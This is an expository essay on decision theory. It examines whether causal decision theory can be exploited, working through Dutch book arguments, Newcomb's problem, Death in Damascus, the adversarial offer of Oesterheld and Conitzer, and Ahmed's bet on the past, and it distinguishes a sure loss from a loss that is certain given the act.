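# Sure loss and expected loss in arguments that causal decision theory can be exploited

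## Dutch books, Newcomb's problem and the two decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results depend partly on facts she does not know. Two versions have competed since the 1970s. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed her credences (degrees of belief, measured from 0 to 1) about what the act cannot affect. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on performing it. The recommended act is the same under both theories for most ordinary choices, but it can differ when someone has predicted the choice and arranged the payoffs accordingly.

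Critics of CDT have used that gap to design schemes in which a predictor takes the agent's money. She ends up poorer whatever happens in some of these schemes, but in many others she loses only on average, and the two camps disagree about how to calculate the average. Whether either kind of loss counts against CDT depends on which losses show irrationality, and the usual model for that comes from the Dutch book argument, an older argument about betting.

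### A sure loss from two fair bets

A Dutch book is one or more transactions, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together produce a sure loss. Hájek calls an agent's credences incoherent if bets at prices matching those credences can form a Dutch book.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is then worth $0.60 to her, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain. If a bookie sells her both for $1.20, she loses $0.20 whatever the weather, because exactly one ticket will pay.

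| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Both together | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

Each ticket is fair by her own credences. On the first, she has credence 0.6 that she will gain $0.40 and credence 0.4 that she will lose $0.60, so her expected gain is zero. She is sure to lose on the pair because her two credences add up to 1.2, while the probabilities of two possibilities that exclude each other and cover everything must add up to 1. If both credences had been 0.4, the bookie would have bought the tickets from her instead, paying $0.80 for a pair on which she would have to pay out $1. If they had been 0.6 and 0.4, she would have paid $1 for the pair and got $1 back.

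According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, whenever betting odds break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the odds obey the axioms, no set of bets guarantees a loss to either side, given suitable limits on the kind and number of bets.

The agent loses $0.20 in both columns of the table and cannot affect the weather, so we can calculate her loss without using probabilities. Observers with quite different forecasts agree on the total, and the bookie can work from her prices alone, without a forecast of his own.

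Philosophers call this a pragmatic argument, meaning that it infers a defect in beliefs or choices from the losses they lead to. The agent's credences make certain bets acceptable to her, those bets guarantee a loss, and the argument concludes that the credences are at fault. She may never suffer the loss, since she may never meet a bookie and can always decline to bet. The argument therefore depends on her being vulnerable to the loss, and philosophers disagree about why that vulnerability should count as irrational.

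Critics of CDT use the same form of argument against a rule for choosing. They say that even if an agent who follows CDT has coherent credences, the way she turns those credences into choices exposes her to loss.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example for distinguishing the two theories is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. She knows all this, and her choice cannot change what the boxes contain.

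| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states a further condition that writers often leave implicit: nothing the agent knows about herself should make her think the predictor is more or less accurate in her case. If a philosophy graduate student knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, and that the predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. She is then no longer facing Newcomb's problem.

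### Two ways of taking the average

Both theories rank acts by expected value, an average of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are, but they calculate the weights differently.

A student deciding whether to study for an exam shows why the weights must be chosen carefully. She reasons that studying would spoil her evening for nothing whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as fixed when it depends on what she does. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for the case. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she does not study, she has fun, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Studying therefore has an expected value of 0.1, and not studying −0.6.

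So the columns of a decision table, the states, ought to be independent of the acts, but this independence can be evidential or causal. A state is evidentially independent of an act if the agent would not change her credence in the state on learning that she will perform the act. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. Schwarz presents the whole dispute as a choice between these two readings, where requiring evidential independence gives EDT and requiring causal independence gives CDT.

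The conditional expectation of an act A, the quantity EDT uses, weights each state S by its probability given that the agent performs A:

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂) + …

Here u(A, S) is the value of the outcome when she does A in state S. The causal expectation uses unconditional credences, and its states K must form a partition that she cannot affect, meaning a set of ways the world might be of which exactly one is actual:

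U(A) = P(K₁) × u(A, K₁) + P(K₂) × u(A, K₂) + …

David Lewis gave this second formula in 1981. Each of his states is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. Brian Skyrms had a similar formula, in which each K fixes everything outside her influence and a second average within each K covers whatever she may influence. Allan Gibbard and William Harper instead used the probabilities of conditionals of the form "if she were to do A, S would obtain". These formulations yield the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains.

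For Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, and with value proportional to money, the conditional expectations are

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

and a follower of EDT takes one box. She would do so with a far weaker predictor. By Neal's calculation one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation as soon as accuracy exceeds 0.5005.

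For the causal expectations, let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the box:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy affects the calculation only through p. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both has p = 0.5, and compares $500,000 for one-boxing with $501,000 for two-boxing. An agent who is sure she will take both boxes has p = 0.1, and compares $100,000 with $101,000.

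That last figure is also the conditional expectation of two-boxing. So the committed two-boxer and the follower of EDT agree about what two-boxing is worth but disagree about one-boxing. The two-boxer thinks one-boxing would have brought her $100,000 on average, because the box is probably empty. The follower of EDT values it at $900,000, because people who one-box mostly find the box full.

Unconditional weights can also give EDT's answer if the table's columns are changed to "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and the first column has a weight of 0.9 whichever act she performs. These columns are evidentially independent of her choice but not causally independent of it, because the forecast has already been made and her choice determines whether it was correct. The conditional formula gives the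 same value on any partition fine enough to determine everything she cares about. The simple causal formula does not, so a causal decision theorist has to choose the columns carefully.

### Causal dominance

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column of the payoff table, and the agent cannot affect which column she is in, which is why p dropped out. One act causally dominates another when it does better in every state and the agent cannot affect which state she is in. A causally dominant act has the best causal expectation whatever the agent's credences. The student's argument against studying had the same form, but it failed because she could affect which column she was in.

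Schwarz adds a version of the argument that needs no formula. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped fill the boxes and will signal which choice would get her more money. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million, because taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more in either case. The agent therefore knows the advice before it comes, and it would be odd to refuse advice she knows a better-informed and well-meaning friend would give.

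One-boxers answer that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, and that two-boxers foreseeably end up poorer. Sjölander (2026) reports in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that decades of debate have produced no consensus on such cases. Neal, who defends two-boxing, blames the stalemate on vague descriptions of how the predictor works. Those details matter because the case for two-boxing depends on the claim that the agent cannot control what is in the box. If the predictor fully simulated her thoughts, she could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation, so her choice might determine what goes into the box. On Neal's analysis, CDT itself would then have her take one box.

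### Death in Damascus

When no act is dominant, p matters, and it can change while the agent deliberates. Gibbard and Harper gave the best-known example in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death follows an appointment book, written weeks ago from reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in that day.

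Suppose the book is right nine times in ten, whichever city he ends up in. If the man is 80% confident that he will flee to Aleppo, his credence that the book says Aleppo is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. His causal expectation of surviving is then 0.26 in Aleppo and 0.74 in Damascus, so staying looks safer. But if he becomes confident of staying, the same calculation makes Aleppo look safer, so whichever city he favours, he has evidence that he would be better off in the other.

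Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, describes this process using Skyrms's model of deliberation. The agent becomes more confident that she will perform an act exactly when it looks better than her present expectation for the problem as a whole. She then revises her credences about the states to match and evaluates the acts again. Under plausible assumptions, the man settles at a credence of 0.5 in each city, a stable state of indecision in which both acts look equally good to him. He still has to be somewhere tomorrow, and Armendt's practical advice to anyone who sees where such a deliberation is heading is to pick one of the acts.

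A stable resting point can still leave the man with poor prospects. At that point, his causal expectation of surviving is 0.5 in either city. But his probability of surviving is only 0.1 conditional on either going to Aleppo or staying, because the book is right nine times in ten whatever he ends up doing. If he could decide by tossing a coin that the book's author could not predict, his chances really would be even.

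The resting point can be an uneven split. Schwarz (2021), in *CDT for reflective agents*, works through a case of Andy Egan's in which a button kills all psychopaths. The agent would welcome that unless she is one herself, and she believes that only a psychopath would press the button. If pressing is worth −90 to her if she is a psychopath and 10 if she is not, and doing nothing is worth 0, she comes to rest 10% inclined to press. Her credence that she is a psychopath is then also 0.1, so pressing has a causal expectation of 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as doing nothing.

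Schwarz has treated this condition as a distinct state of mind from which some chancy process below the level of reasoning selects the act. Frank Arntzenius seems to hold that it is only the agent's uncertainty about what she will do. On both views she needs credences about her own choice, and Isaac Levi denied that a deliberating agent can have any. James Joyce replied that she can, although bets are a poor way to measure them, since a bet on her own act may change how likely she is to perform it.

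### The versions of CDT

Anyone who argues that CDT can be exploited has to specify which version. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes CDT as "a family of views" whose members agree about causal dominance, and therefore about Newcomb's problem, but disagree about much else. In one of his examples, an agent chooses between two acts, Up and Down, after a very accurate predictor has forecast the choice.

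| | Predicted Up | Predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

Neither act dominates, and both are stable. An agent sure of choosing Up expects 34 from Up and 22 from Down, while an agent sure of choosing Down expects 44 from Down and 40 from Up.

The simplest version of CDT uses only the credences the agent holds before deliberation in the causal formula. On this table, it recommends Up if the agent's initial credence that the predictor forecast Up is above 0.25, and Down if it is below. In Damascus, the man flees if he starts out thinking that the book probably names Damascus. Egan read CDT this way and objected that an agent who begins confident that she is not a psychopath would press the button, although pressing it is her best evidence that she is one. Armendt replies that CDT was never tied to initial views, and that the agent should use whatever credences she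 has when deliberation ends, whether or not she has reached a resting point. Joyce goes further, arguing that the agent's own deliberation gives her free and relevant information, so she must keep using it until it runs out. With Up and Down, her initial credences then determine where she comes to rest, so Weatherson counts Joyce among those whose verdict depends on them.

A second version requires an act to be ratifiable, meaning that it still has the best causal expectation once the agent is confident of performing it. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable. Up and Down are both ratifiable, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them, while in Damascus neither choice of city is ratifiable. Skyrms found a worse difficulty, which Schwarz illustrates in *Back to ratificationism?* with an agent who may open a black box, a white box or neither, and who receives one cent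 for opening neither. If the predictor foresaw black, the white box contains $1,000,000 and the black box $2. If it foresaw white, the black box contains $1,000 and the white box $1. If it foresaw neither, both boxes are empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable act, but it is a silly one, because she can be practically sure of at least a dollar by opening either box.

Permissive versions allow any stable choice, so both Up and Down are rational. Weatherson places Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco in this group. Best-equilibrium versions allow only the stable choice with the highest expected value, given that the agent makes it. Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson therefore favour Down, because 44 is more than 34. EDT also chooses Down, but it disagrees with best-equilibrium versions in Newcomb's problem, where they rule out one-boxing because it is unstable. Another group, including Dmitri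 Gallow and David Barnett, weighs how strongly each act supports itself. For two acts, this amounts to comparing the sums of the rows, so they choose Up, which has 74 to Down's 66.

Schwarz leans towards the best-equilibrium view, and would count states of indecision among the options. This fixes both problems with ratifiability. The man in Damascus now has a ratifiable option, which is to be evenly undecided, and in the example with the boxes, being undecided between black and white is ratifiable and better than opening neither. Schwarz also points out a case that this does not solve. Suppose Death's predictions are right only 60% of the time, and Death's sister will kill the man as soon as he ends up undecided. Simply choosing either city would give him a 40% chance of survival, but neither choice is ratifiable and indecision is fatal. Schwarz thinks a decision theory should offer this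 man some guidance, but is not sure what.

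## The adversarial offer: a single choice with an expected loss

Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem usually misses out on a million dollars, but she doesn't lose anything she already had. She would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play, because she expects the opaque box to be empty. To show that CDT can be exploited, a critic needs a case in which the agent could keep her money but hands some of it over. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed such a case, the adversarial offer, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

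A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. So if she predicted that he would buy box 1, only box 2 contains money, and if she predicted that he would buy nothing, both boxes do. They both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, whatever he does. He is risk-neutral, so an even chance of $2 is worth $1 to him, and he has no randomising device whose result she cannot predict.

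Suppose he buys box 1. It contains $3 only if the seller's prediction was wrong. Any wrong prediction will do, because she fills box 1 both when she predicts that he will buy box 2 and when she predicts that he will buy nothing. The conditional expectation is therefore

V(buy box 1) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

and the same goes for box 2. Declining is worth 0, so a follower of EDT declines. The seller expects to make $0.25 on every sale, which gives her a reason to seek out followers of CDT (causalists) and make them the offer. Nobody has a comparable reason to put them in Newcomb's problem.

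### Why some box always looks worth buying

The seller filled the boxes yesterday, so the buyer's choice cannot affect what they contain. His causal expectation for a box therefore uses his unconditional credence that it contains money. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. She made exactly one of these predictions, so

p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1

Box 1 contains money if she predicted box 2 or no purchase, and box 2 contains money if she predicted box 1 or no purchase:

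P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

These two probabilities add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂, which equals 1 + p₀ and so is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below 0.5. At least one box therefore has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing $3, and the causal expectation of buying it is at least

0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50

For example, a buyer with p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and p₀ = 0.2 thinks box 1 is full with probability 0.5 and box 2 with probability 0.7. The causal expectation is $0.50 for buying box 1 and $1.10 for buying box 2, so he buys box 2.

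This proof works because the buyer knows that at least one box contains $3, whatever the seller predicted. It does not depend on the seller's accuracy.

### How accurate the seller must be

An accuracy of 75% may sound like a lot to ask, but the scheme needs much less. Let the seller be right with probability 0.5 + e, and let her put a prize of x dollars, instead of $3, in each box she predicts he will not buy. By the proof above, the buyer thinks some box has at least an even chance of containing the prize, so he is sure to want a box if x/2 is more than 1, which means x > 2. The seller pays out with probability 0.5 − e, so she makes a profit if (0.5 − e)x is less than 1. Together the two conditions are

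2 < x < 2/(1 − 2e)

At 75% accuracy, e is 0.25 and the prize can be any amount between $2 and $4. At 51%, the upper limit is about $2.04. With a prize of $2.02, the buyer would still be tempted and the seller would earn about one cent per sale on average.

A seller who fills one of the boxes at random will be right half the time about someone who is going to buy one of them. Any accuracy above that is enough to exploit a causalist, so Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a causalist is safe only if he is completely unpredictable. Most people are at least somewhat predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, where predictability is also a disadvantage, players fall into patterns, and one online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost.

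### The buyer's view after the purchase

Before he paid, the buyer in the example valued box 2 at 0.7 × $3 = $2.10. Once he has bought it, he knows that the seller had a 75% chance of predicting this, so his credence that the box contains money falls to 0.25. Its value to him falls to $0.75, which is what the seller thought it was worth all along. He has learned only what he chose, and he could have worked out beforehand that learning it would have this effect.

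There is a separate dispute about whether causalists can dismiss the $0.25 loss because it is a conditional expectation. But as soon as the buyer pays, he himself expects to lose $0.25. In an extended version of the case, he foresees this and pays a fee to avoid the offer.

He would have regretted the other two choices as well, so none of his three options is ratifiable. Box 1 is empty only if the seller predicted he would buy it, so after buying box 2 he thinks box 1 is full with probability at least 0.75 and wishes he had bought it instead. If he is sure he will decline, he thinks the seller probably foresaw this and filled both boxes, so he expects to profit by paying $1 for either.

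### Revising credences during deliberation

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer acts on the credences he holds before deliberation. Revising them during deliberation, as Armendt and Joyce recommend, won't by itself prevent his expected loss, because the bound of $0.50 holds for every set of credences, so declining never looks best. In Skyrms's model, he becomes less and less inclined to decline. Leaning towards either box makes the other look better, so he ends up evenly divided between the two. Buying either box then has a causal expectation of about $0.69, if the seller's errors fall equally on the two options he doesn't take. If he then picks one, as Armendt advises, and the seller can foresee which, she makes her expected $0.25.

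In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz reaches a different verdict by allowing only ratifiable choices. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable, so the buyer cannot rationally choose any of them and should remain undecided.

The buyer's prospects depend on whether the seller can foresee how his indecision will end. If she can't, he has at least an even chance of ending up with a full box and expects to gain $0.50 or more, while the follower of EDT gains nothing. If she can, even indecision is unstable, so he has no stable option. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is still better than buying in that case, but could also understand someone who held that the norms of rationality don't settle the choice. The causal expectations don't support the intuition, though it is hard to resist. One of the boxes always has a higher causal expectation than declining, so a causalist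 who shares the intuition needs some further rule.

### Tossing a coin

If the buyer had a coin whose result the seller could not predict, he could let it choose his box and gain at least $0.50 on average, because at least one box is full. But under CDT he never has a positive reason to toss it. The causal expectation of a fair toss is halfway between those of the two boxes, so at best it ties with buying the better one outright. A buyer who settles ties by alphabetical order follows CDT correctly and remains predictable. If the seller always adds an extra cent to box 1, the boxes may not tie, and CDT would then require buying the better box over tossing the coin.

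Versions of CDT that insist on ratifiable options do require the toss. The seller can try to counter this by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise, and then no option is ratifiable. But the proof relied on at least one box always being full, which is no longer true. A buyer who suspects that she predicted a toss may now decline on good causal grounds.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the seller watch the buyer. If she sees him toss a coin, she removes the money from both boxes. Tossing now causes a loss, so CDT rules it out, and the buyer faces the original offer again. They also sketch a version without surveillance, in which the seller raises the prizes enough to outweigh the buyer's suspicion that both boxes are empty.

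Neal questions whether it makes sense to forbid randomising. The argument concerns Newcomb insurance, a puzzle in which the agent takes one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw that choice. Suppose a display shows her tentative choice, a button switches it, and the displayed choice becomes final at some unknown moment in the last ten minutes. Each tentative choice makes the other look better, so she keeps pressing the button, and her final choice is effectively random. Forbidding randomising would then mean forbidding her to use CDT. Neal suggests that the argument might also apply to the adversarial offer but leaves the question open.

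It would have to show a great deal there, since the seller can profit from an edge of one percentage point. It also has trouble with one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, in which the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code. She can predict the program's choice perfectly however long it vacillates. A causalist could answer that such a program is not really following CDT, but Oesterheld and Conitzer find that answer unsatisfactory, and it does seem a large concession for a theory of rational choice.

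### Buyers without precise credences

The proof assumes that the buyer has a single number for each of p₀, p₁ and p₂, but he may have no basis for one. Suppose instead that his opinion is a set of probability functions, and he judges each option by its lowest causal expectation across the set, a rule called maxmin. If one function gives box 1 only a 0.25 probability of being full, and another gives box 2 the same probability, then buying either box is worth −$0.25 at worst. Declining is worth $0, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that is $1,000 better on every function. Oesterheld and Conitzer count this approach among the modifications of CDT worth considering. It leads him to decline only if his range of opinion is wide, since for each box the set must include a function that puts its probability of being full below one third.

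Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, argues that the evidence in such cases may rule out precise credences. Suppose you draw a ball from a box of coloured balls, knowing that some of them have red spots and that exactly one of the three blue ones does. Your credence that your ball has a spot, given that it is blue, should be 1/3, but you have nothing to base an unconditional credence on. A predictor's track record likewise shows how often she is right about people who choose a given option, but not how likely she is to have predicted that option this time. Without unconditional credences, the causal expectations are undefined, and CDT does not recommend buying or any other option.

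Borchert's main example is Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater, which closely resembles the adversarial offer. An agent may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. If the predictor expected her to take a box, all $100 is in the other box. If it expected her to take the envelope, each box contains $50. The causal expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, although people who take a box mostly get nothing.

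Borchert argues that the missing numbers matter because, although any numbers would make some box better than the safe option, it isn't always the same box. For example, suppose you can take a sure $10 or one of two gambles. The first gamble pays $11 in one state and nothing in the other, and the second pays the reverse. In each state one of the gambles pays more than $10, but taking the sure $10 is sensible unless you are very confident about the state.

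Another reply is that the buyer can work out the missing credences from how likely he thinks he is to choose each option. Borchert objects that the buyer could then buy box 2 because he is confident that he will buy box 1, which makes no sense for someone who knows he follows CDT. Joyce answers that the buyer's reason for buying box 2 is his credence that it contains money, wherever that credence came from.

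Even if the credences are imprecise, whether the agent buys depends on the decision rule. Levi's rule permits any option that is best on at least one credence function in the set. Declining is best on none, so an agent who follows Levi's rule still buys. Maxmin avoids the purchase, but it can lead an agent to refuse new information. There is also some doubt about whether one can defend both the safe option and two-boxing. *Newcomb, Frustrated*, by Borchert and Spencer, combines the two problems in a single case to show how hard this is.

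### Risk aversion

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, keeps the precise credences but drops risk neutrality, using Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. This theory allows an agent to be averse to risk in value itself, beyond the aversion to monetary risk that arises because an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Buchak starts from an option's worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The result is the ordinary expectation when r(p) = p, while r(p) = p² gives less weight to good outcomes that are less than certain.

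Suppose an agent facing the Frustrater has a credence of 0.5 that it foresaw the envelope and 0.25 for each box. She has a 0.75 chance of getting at least $50 from a box and a 0.25 chance of getting $100, so with r(p) = p² a box is worth

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

and she takes the envelope. Solomon concedes that she would prefer a box if she were sure enough that the predictor foresaw the envelope, and so claims only that taking the envelope can be rational. When deliberation is added, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she comes to rest about 85% inclined to take it.

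The same attitude to risk gives much less protection against the adversarial offer. A box that is full with probability p is worth −1 + 3p², which is positive once p exceeds about 0.58. A buyer who is certain that the seller predicted a purchase, and who thinks either box equally likely, has p = 0.5 for both and declines. But the two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, where p₀ is the probability that the seller predicted he would decline, so at least one box is worth buying once p₀ exceeds about 0.155. A buyer who is sure he will decline has p₀ = 0.75. If he deliberates until all three options look equally good, he is only about 5% inclined to decline, again assuming that the seller's errors are evenly split. The seller can also raise the prize to $3.90 and still expect a profit of 2.5 cents, and then he buys unless p₀ is below about 0.013.

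The difference lies in what the boxes contain when the predictor expects the safe choice. In the Frustrater, each box then holds $50, only $10 more than the envelope. In the adversarial offer, each holds $3 and costs $1. A buyer who is confident that he will decline would have to be far more averse to risk than in Solomon's example to still want to decline.

Solomon also allows causalists who think it irrational to be averse to risk in value itself to explain away the appeal of the safe option as a mistake. In the adversarial offer, they would then have to defend buying the box.

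## What counts as a loss in every state

A sure loss is a loss in every column of a decision table, so whether an act has one depends on how the columns divide up the possibilities. The student who decided not to study used one column for passing and one for failing. Studying leaves her 4 worse off if she is going to pass and 6 worse off if she is going to fail, so her table shows it as a loss in every state. Her mistake was to use these columns even though studying would raise her chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9.

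Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that "pass" and "fail" are logically independent of studying, a weak standard that requires only that every combination of act and state be possible. The student might study and fail, or pass without studying. But passing and failing are neither evidentially nor causally independent of studying, so her table is unacceptable under both EDT and CDT.

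To repair it, we can use columns that describe how her result depends on studying:

| | Would pass either way | Would pass only by studying | Would fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

If studying never makes anyone fail, her credences in these columns are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The expected values are again 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, but studying is now better by 3 in the middle column, so it is no longer a loss in every state. Lewis called states of this kind dependency hypotheses and used them in his formula for CDT.

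### The adversarial offer in two tables

In the adversarial offer, a box costs $1 and contains $3 if the seller predicted that the buyer would not buy it. With her prediction as the state, the buyer's gains and losses are:

| | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The same offer looks different if the states are whether she predicted correctly:

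| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

Both tables give the payoffs correctly, and each purchase avoids a loss in at least one column of each table. As in Newcomb's problem, the buyer cannot affect the seller's prediction, but his choice helps determine whether it was correct.

If the seller is infallible, the column "prediction wrong" has a probability of zero, and deleting it leaves a single column in which each purchase loses $1. The table of predictions doesn't change, and buying either box still gains $2 in two of its three columns. CDT still recommends buying, because the proof that some box has a causal expectation of at least $0.50 did not depend on the seller's accuracy. The conditional expectation of buying does depend on it, falling from −$0.25 at 75% accuracy to −$0.97 at 99% and −$1 at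 100%.

### Two kinds of guaranteed loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer say that perfect prediction would turn the adversarial offer into a Dutch book. Anyone who bought would be certain to lose a dollar, so the argument would no longer rely on an expected loss. They think this makes the argument more convincing, since EDT and CDT disagree about what an expectation is.

They also anticipate the objection that the bookie in a genuine Dutch book should not know more than the agent. They answer it by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside. If that predictor is infallible, the seller still knows that whichever box she sells will be empty, and so does the buyer.

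A causalist can accept all of this and still deny that the offer is a Dutch book. The agent who bought tickets on both rain and no rain would have lost $0.20 whether or not it rained. The buyer who takes box 1 would have gained $2 if the seller had predicted box 2, and nothing he did prevented her from predicting that. He can be sure that she didn't, but only by inferring it from his own purchase.

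The disagreement is about two different guarantees. An act A brings a sure loss if its total payoff is negative in every cell K of a partition of states that the agent cannot affect:

u(A, K) < 0 for every K

A loss is certain given the act if it has probability 1 conditional on the act, even if some state the agent cannot affect would have made the act profitable:

P(loss | A) = 1

Every sure loss is also certain given the act, because an act that loses money in every cell does so however it changes the cells' probabilities. But a loss can be certain given the act without being a sure loss. If the seller is infallible, buying box 1 loses money with probability 1, even though it would have made money in two of the three cells.

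The two guarantees coincide for ordinary bets on the weather. Suppose someone pays $0.60 for a ticket on rain. Her loss is certain given the purchase only if the probability of rain given the purchase is zero. Buying the ticket gives her no evidence about the weather, so the probability of rain must also have been zero beforehand, and dry weather is the only state to which she gives any credence. In general, if P(K | A) = P(K) for every state K, a loss that is certain given the act A is a loss in every state to which the agent gives any credence.

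This holds even if the bookie knows tomorrow's weather. If he offers tickets on rain only before dry days, his offer is evidence that it will stay dry, and a customer who knows his habits can take that into account before she pays. In the adversarial offer, the unfavorable evidence comes from the purchase itself, and CDT ignores that evidence when evaluating the purchase.

So by the usual definition, which requires a sure loss, the infallible version is not a Dutch book. This helps the causalist only a little, because the buyer admits before paying that he will certainly lose if he buys. Some philosophers who take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem have been tempted to take one when the predictor cannot be wrong. But Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, report Seidenfeld's objection that a drop in accuracy from certainty to almost certainty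 should not change what it is rational to do. If he is right, making the predictor perfect adds little to the original offer. To get a sure loss with a fallible predictor, critics need several choices in sequence.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed (2010) used the past and the laws of nature in place of an infallible predictor, which is easy to dismiss as science fiction.

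Suzie must take one of two bets on a proposition P, raising her hand to take Bet 1 or lowering it to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins her $10 if P is true and loses her $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins her $1 if P is true and loses her $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie believes that the past and the laws determine everything she does, and also that she is free, at least in the sense that a decision theory should apply to her choice.

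| | P | Not P |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

If p is her credence in P, the causal expectations are

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever p is. But Suzie knows that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2, so she is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and to win $1 if she takes Bet 2. CDT recommends Bet 1, and EDT recommends Bet 2.

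Suzie's loss is certain given the act, but it is not a sure loss, because Bet 1 would pay $10 if P were true and she cannot affect events in 10 million BC. So far the case resembles the offer with an infallible seller. Ahmed then redraws the table, which makes the case harder for the causalist. Let N be the proposition that nothing has ever broken the actual laws of nature or will break them in the next five minutes. Bet 1 can pay $10 only if Suzie raises her hand after the past and the laws have determined that she will lower it, which would break a law.

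| | N | Not N |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | −$1 | +$10 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie is certain of N, so in taking Bet 1 she is betting against something she is certain of.

These columns correspond to "prediction right" and "prediction wrong" in the adversarial offer. There the causalist could object that the buyer's choice helps to settle whether the seller was right. To object in the same way here, he has to say that Suzie's choice helps to settle whether the laws of nature hold. Lewis's standard account of conditionals roughly implies this, because the causal calculation holds the past fixed and lets the laws vary. If Suzie had acted differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before her choice, and then a small violation of the actual laws, which Lewis called a miracle, would have led her to the other act.

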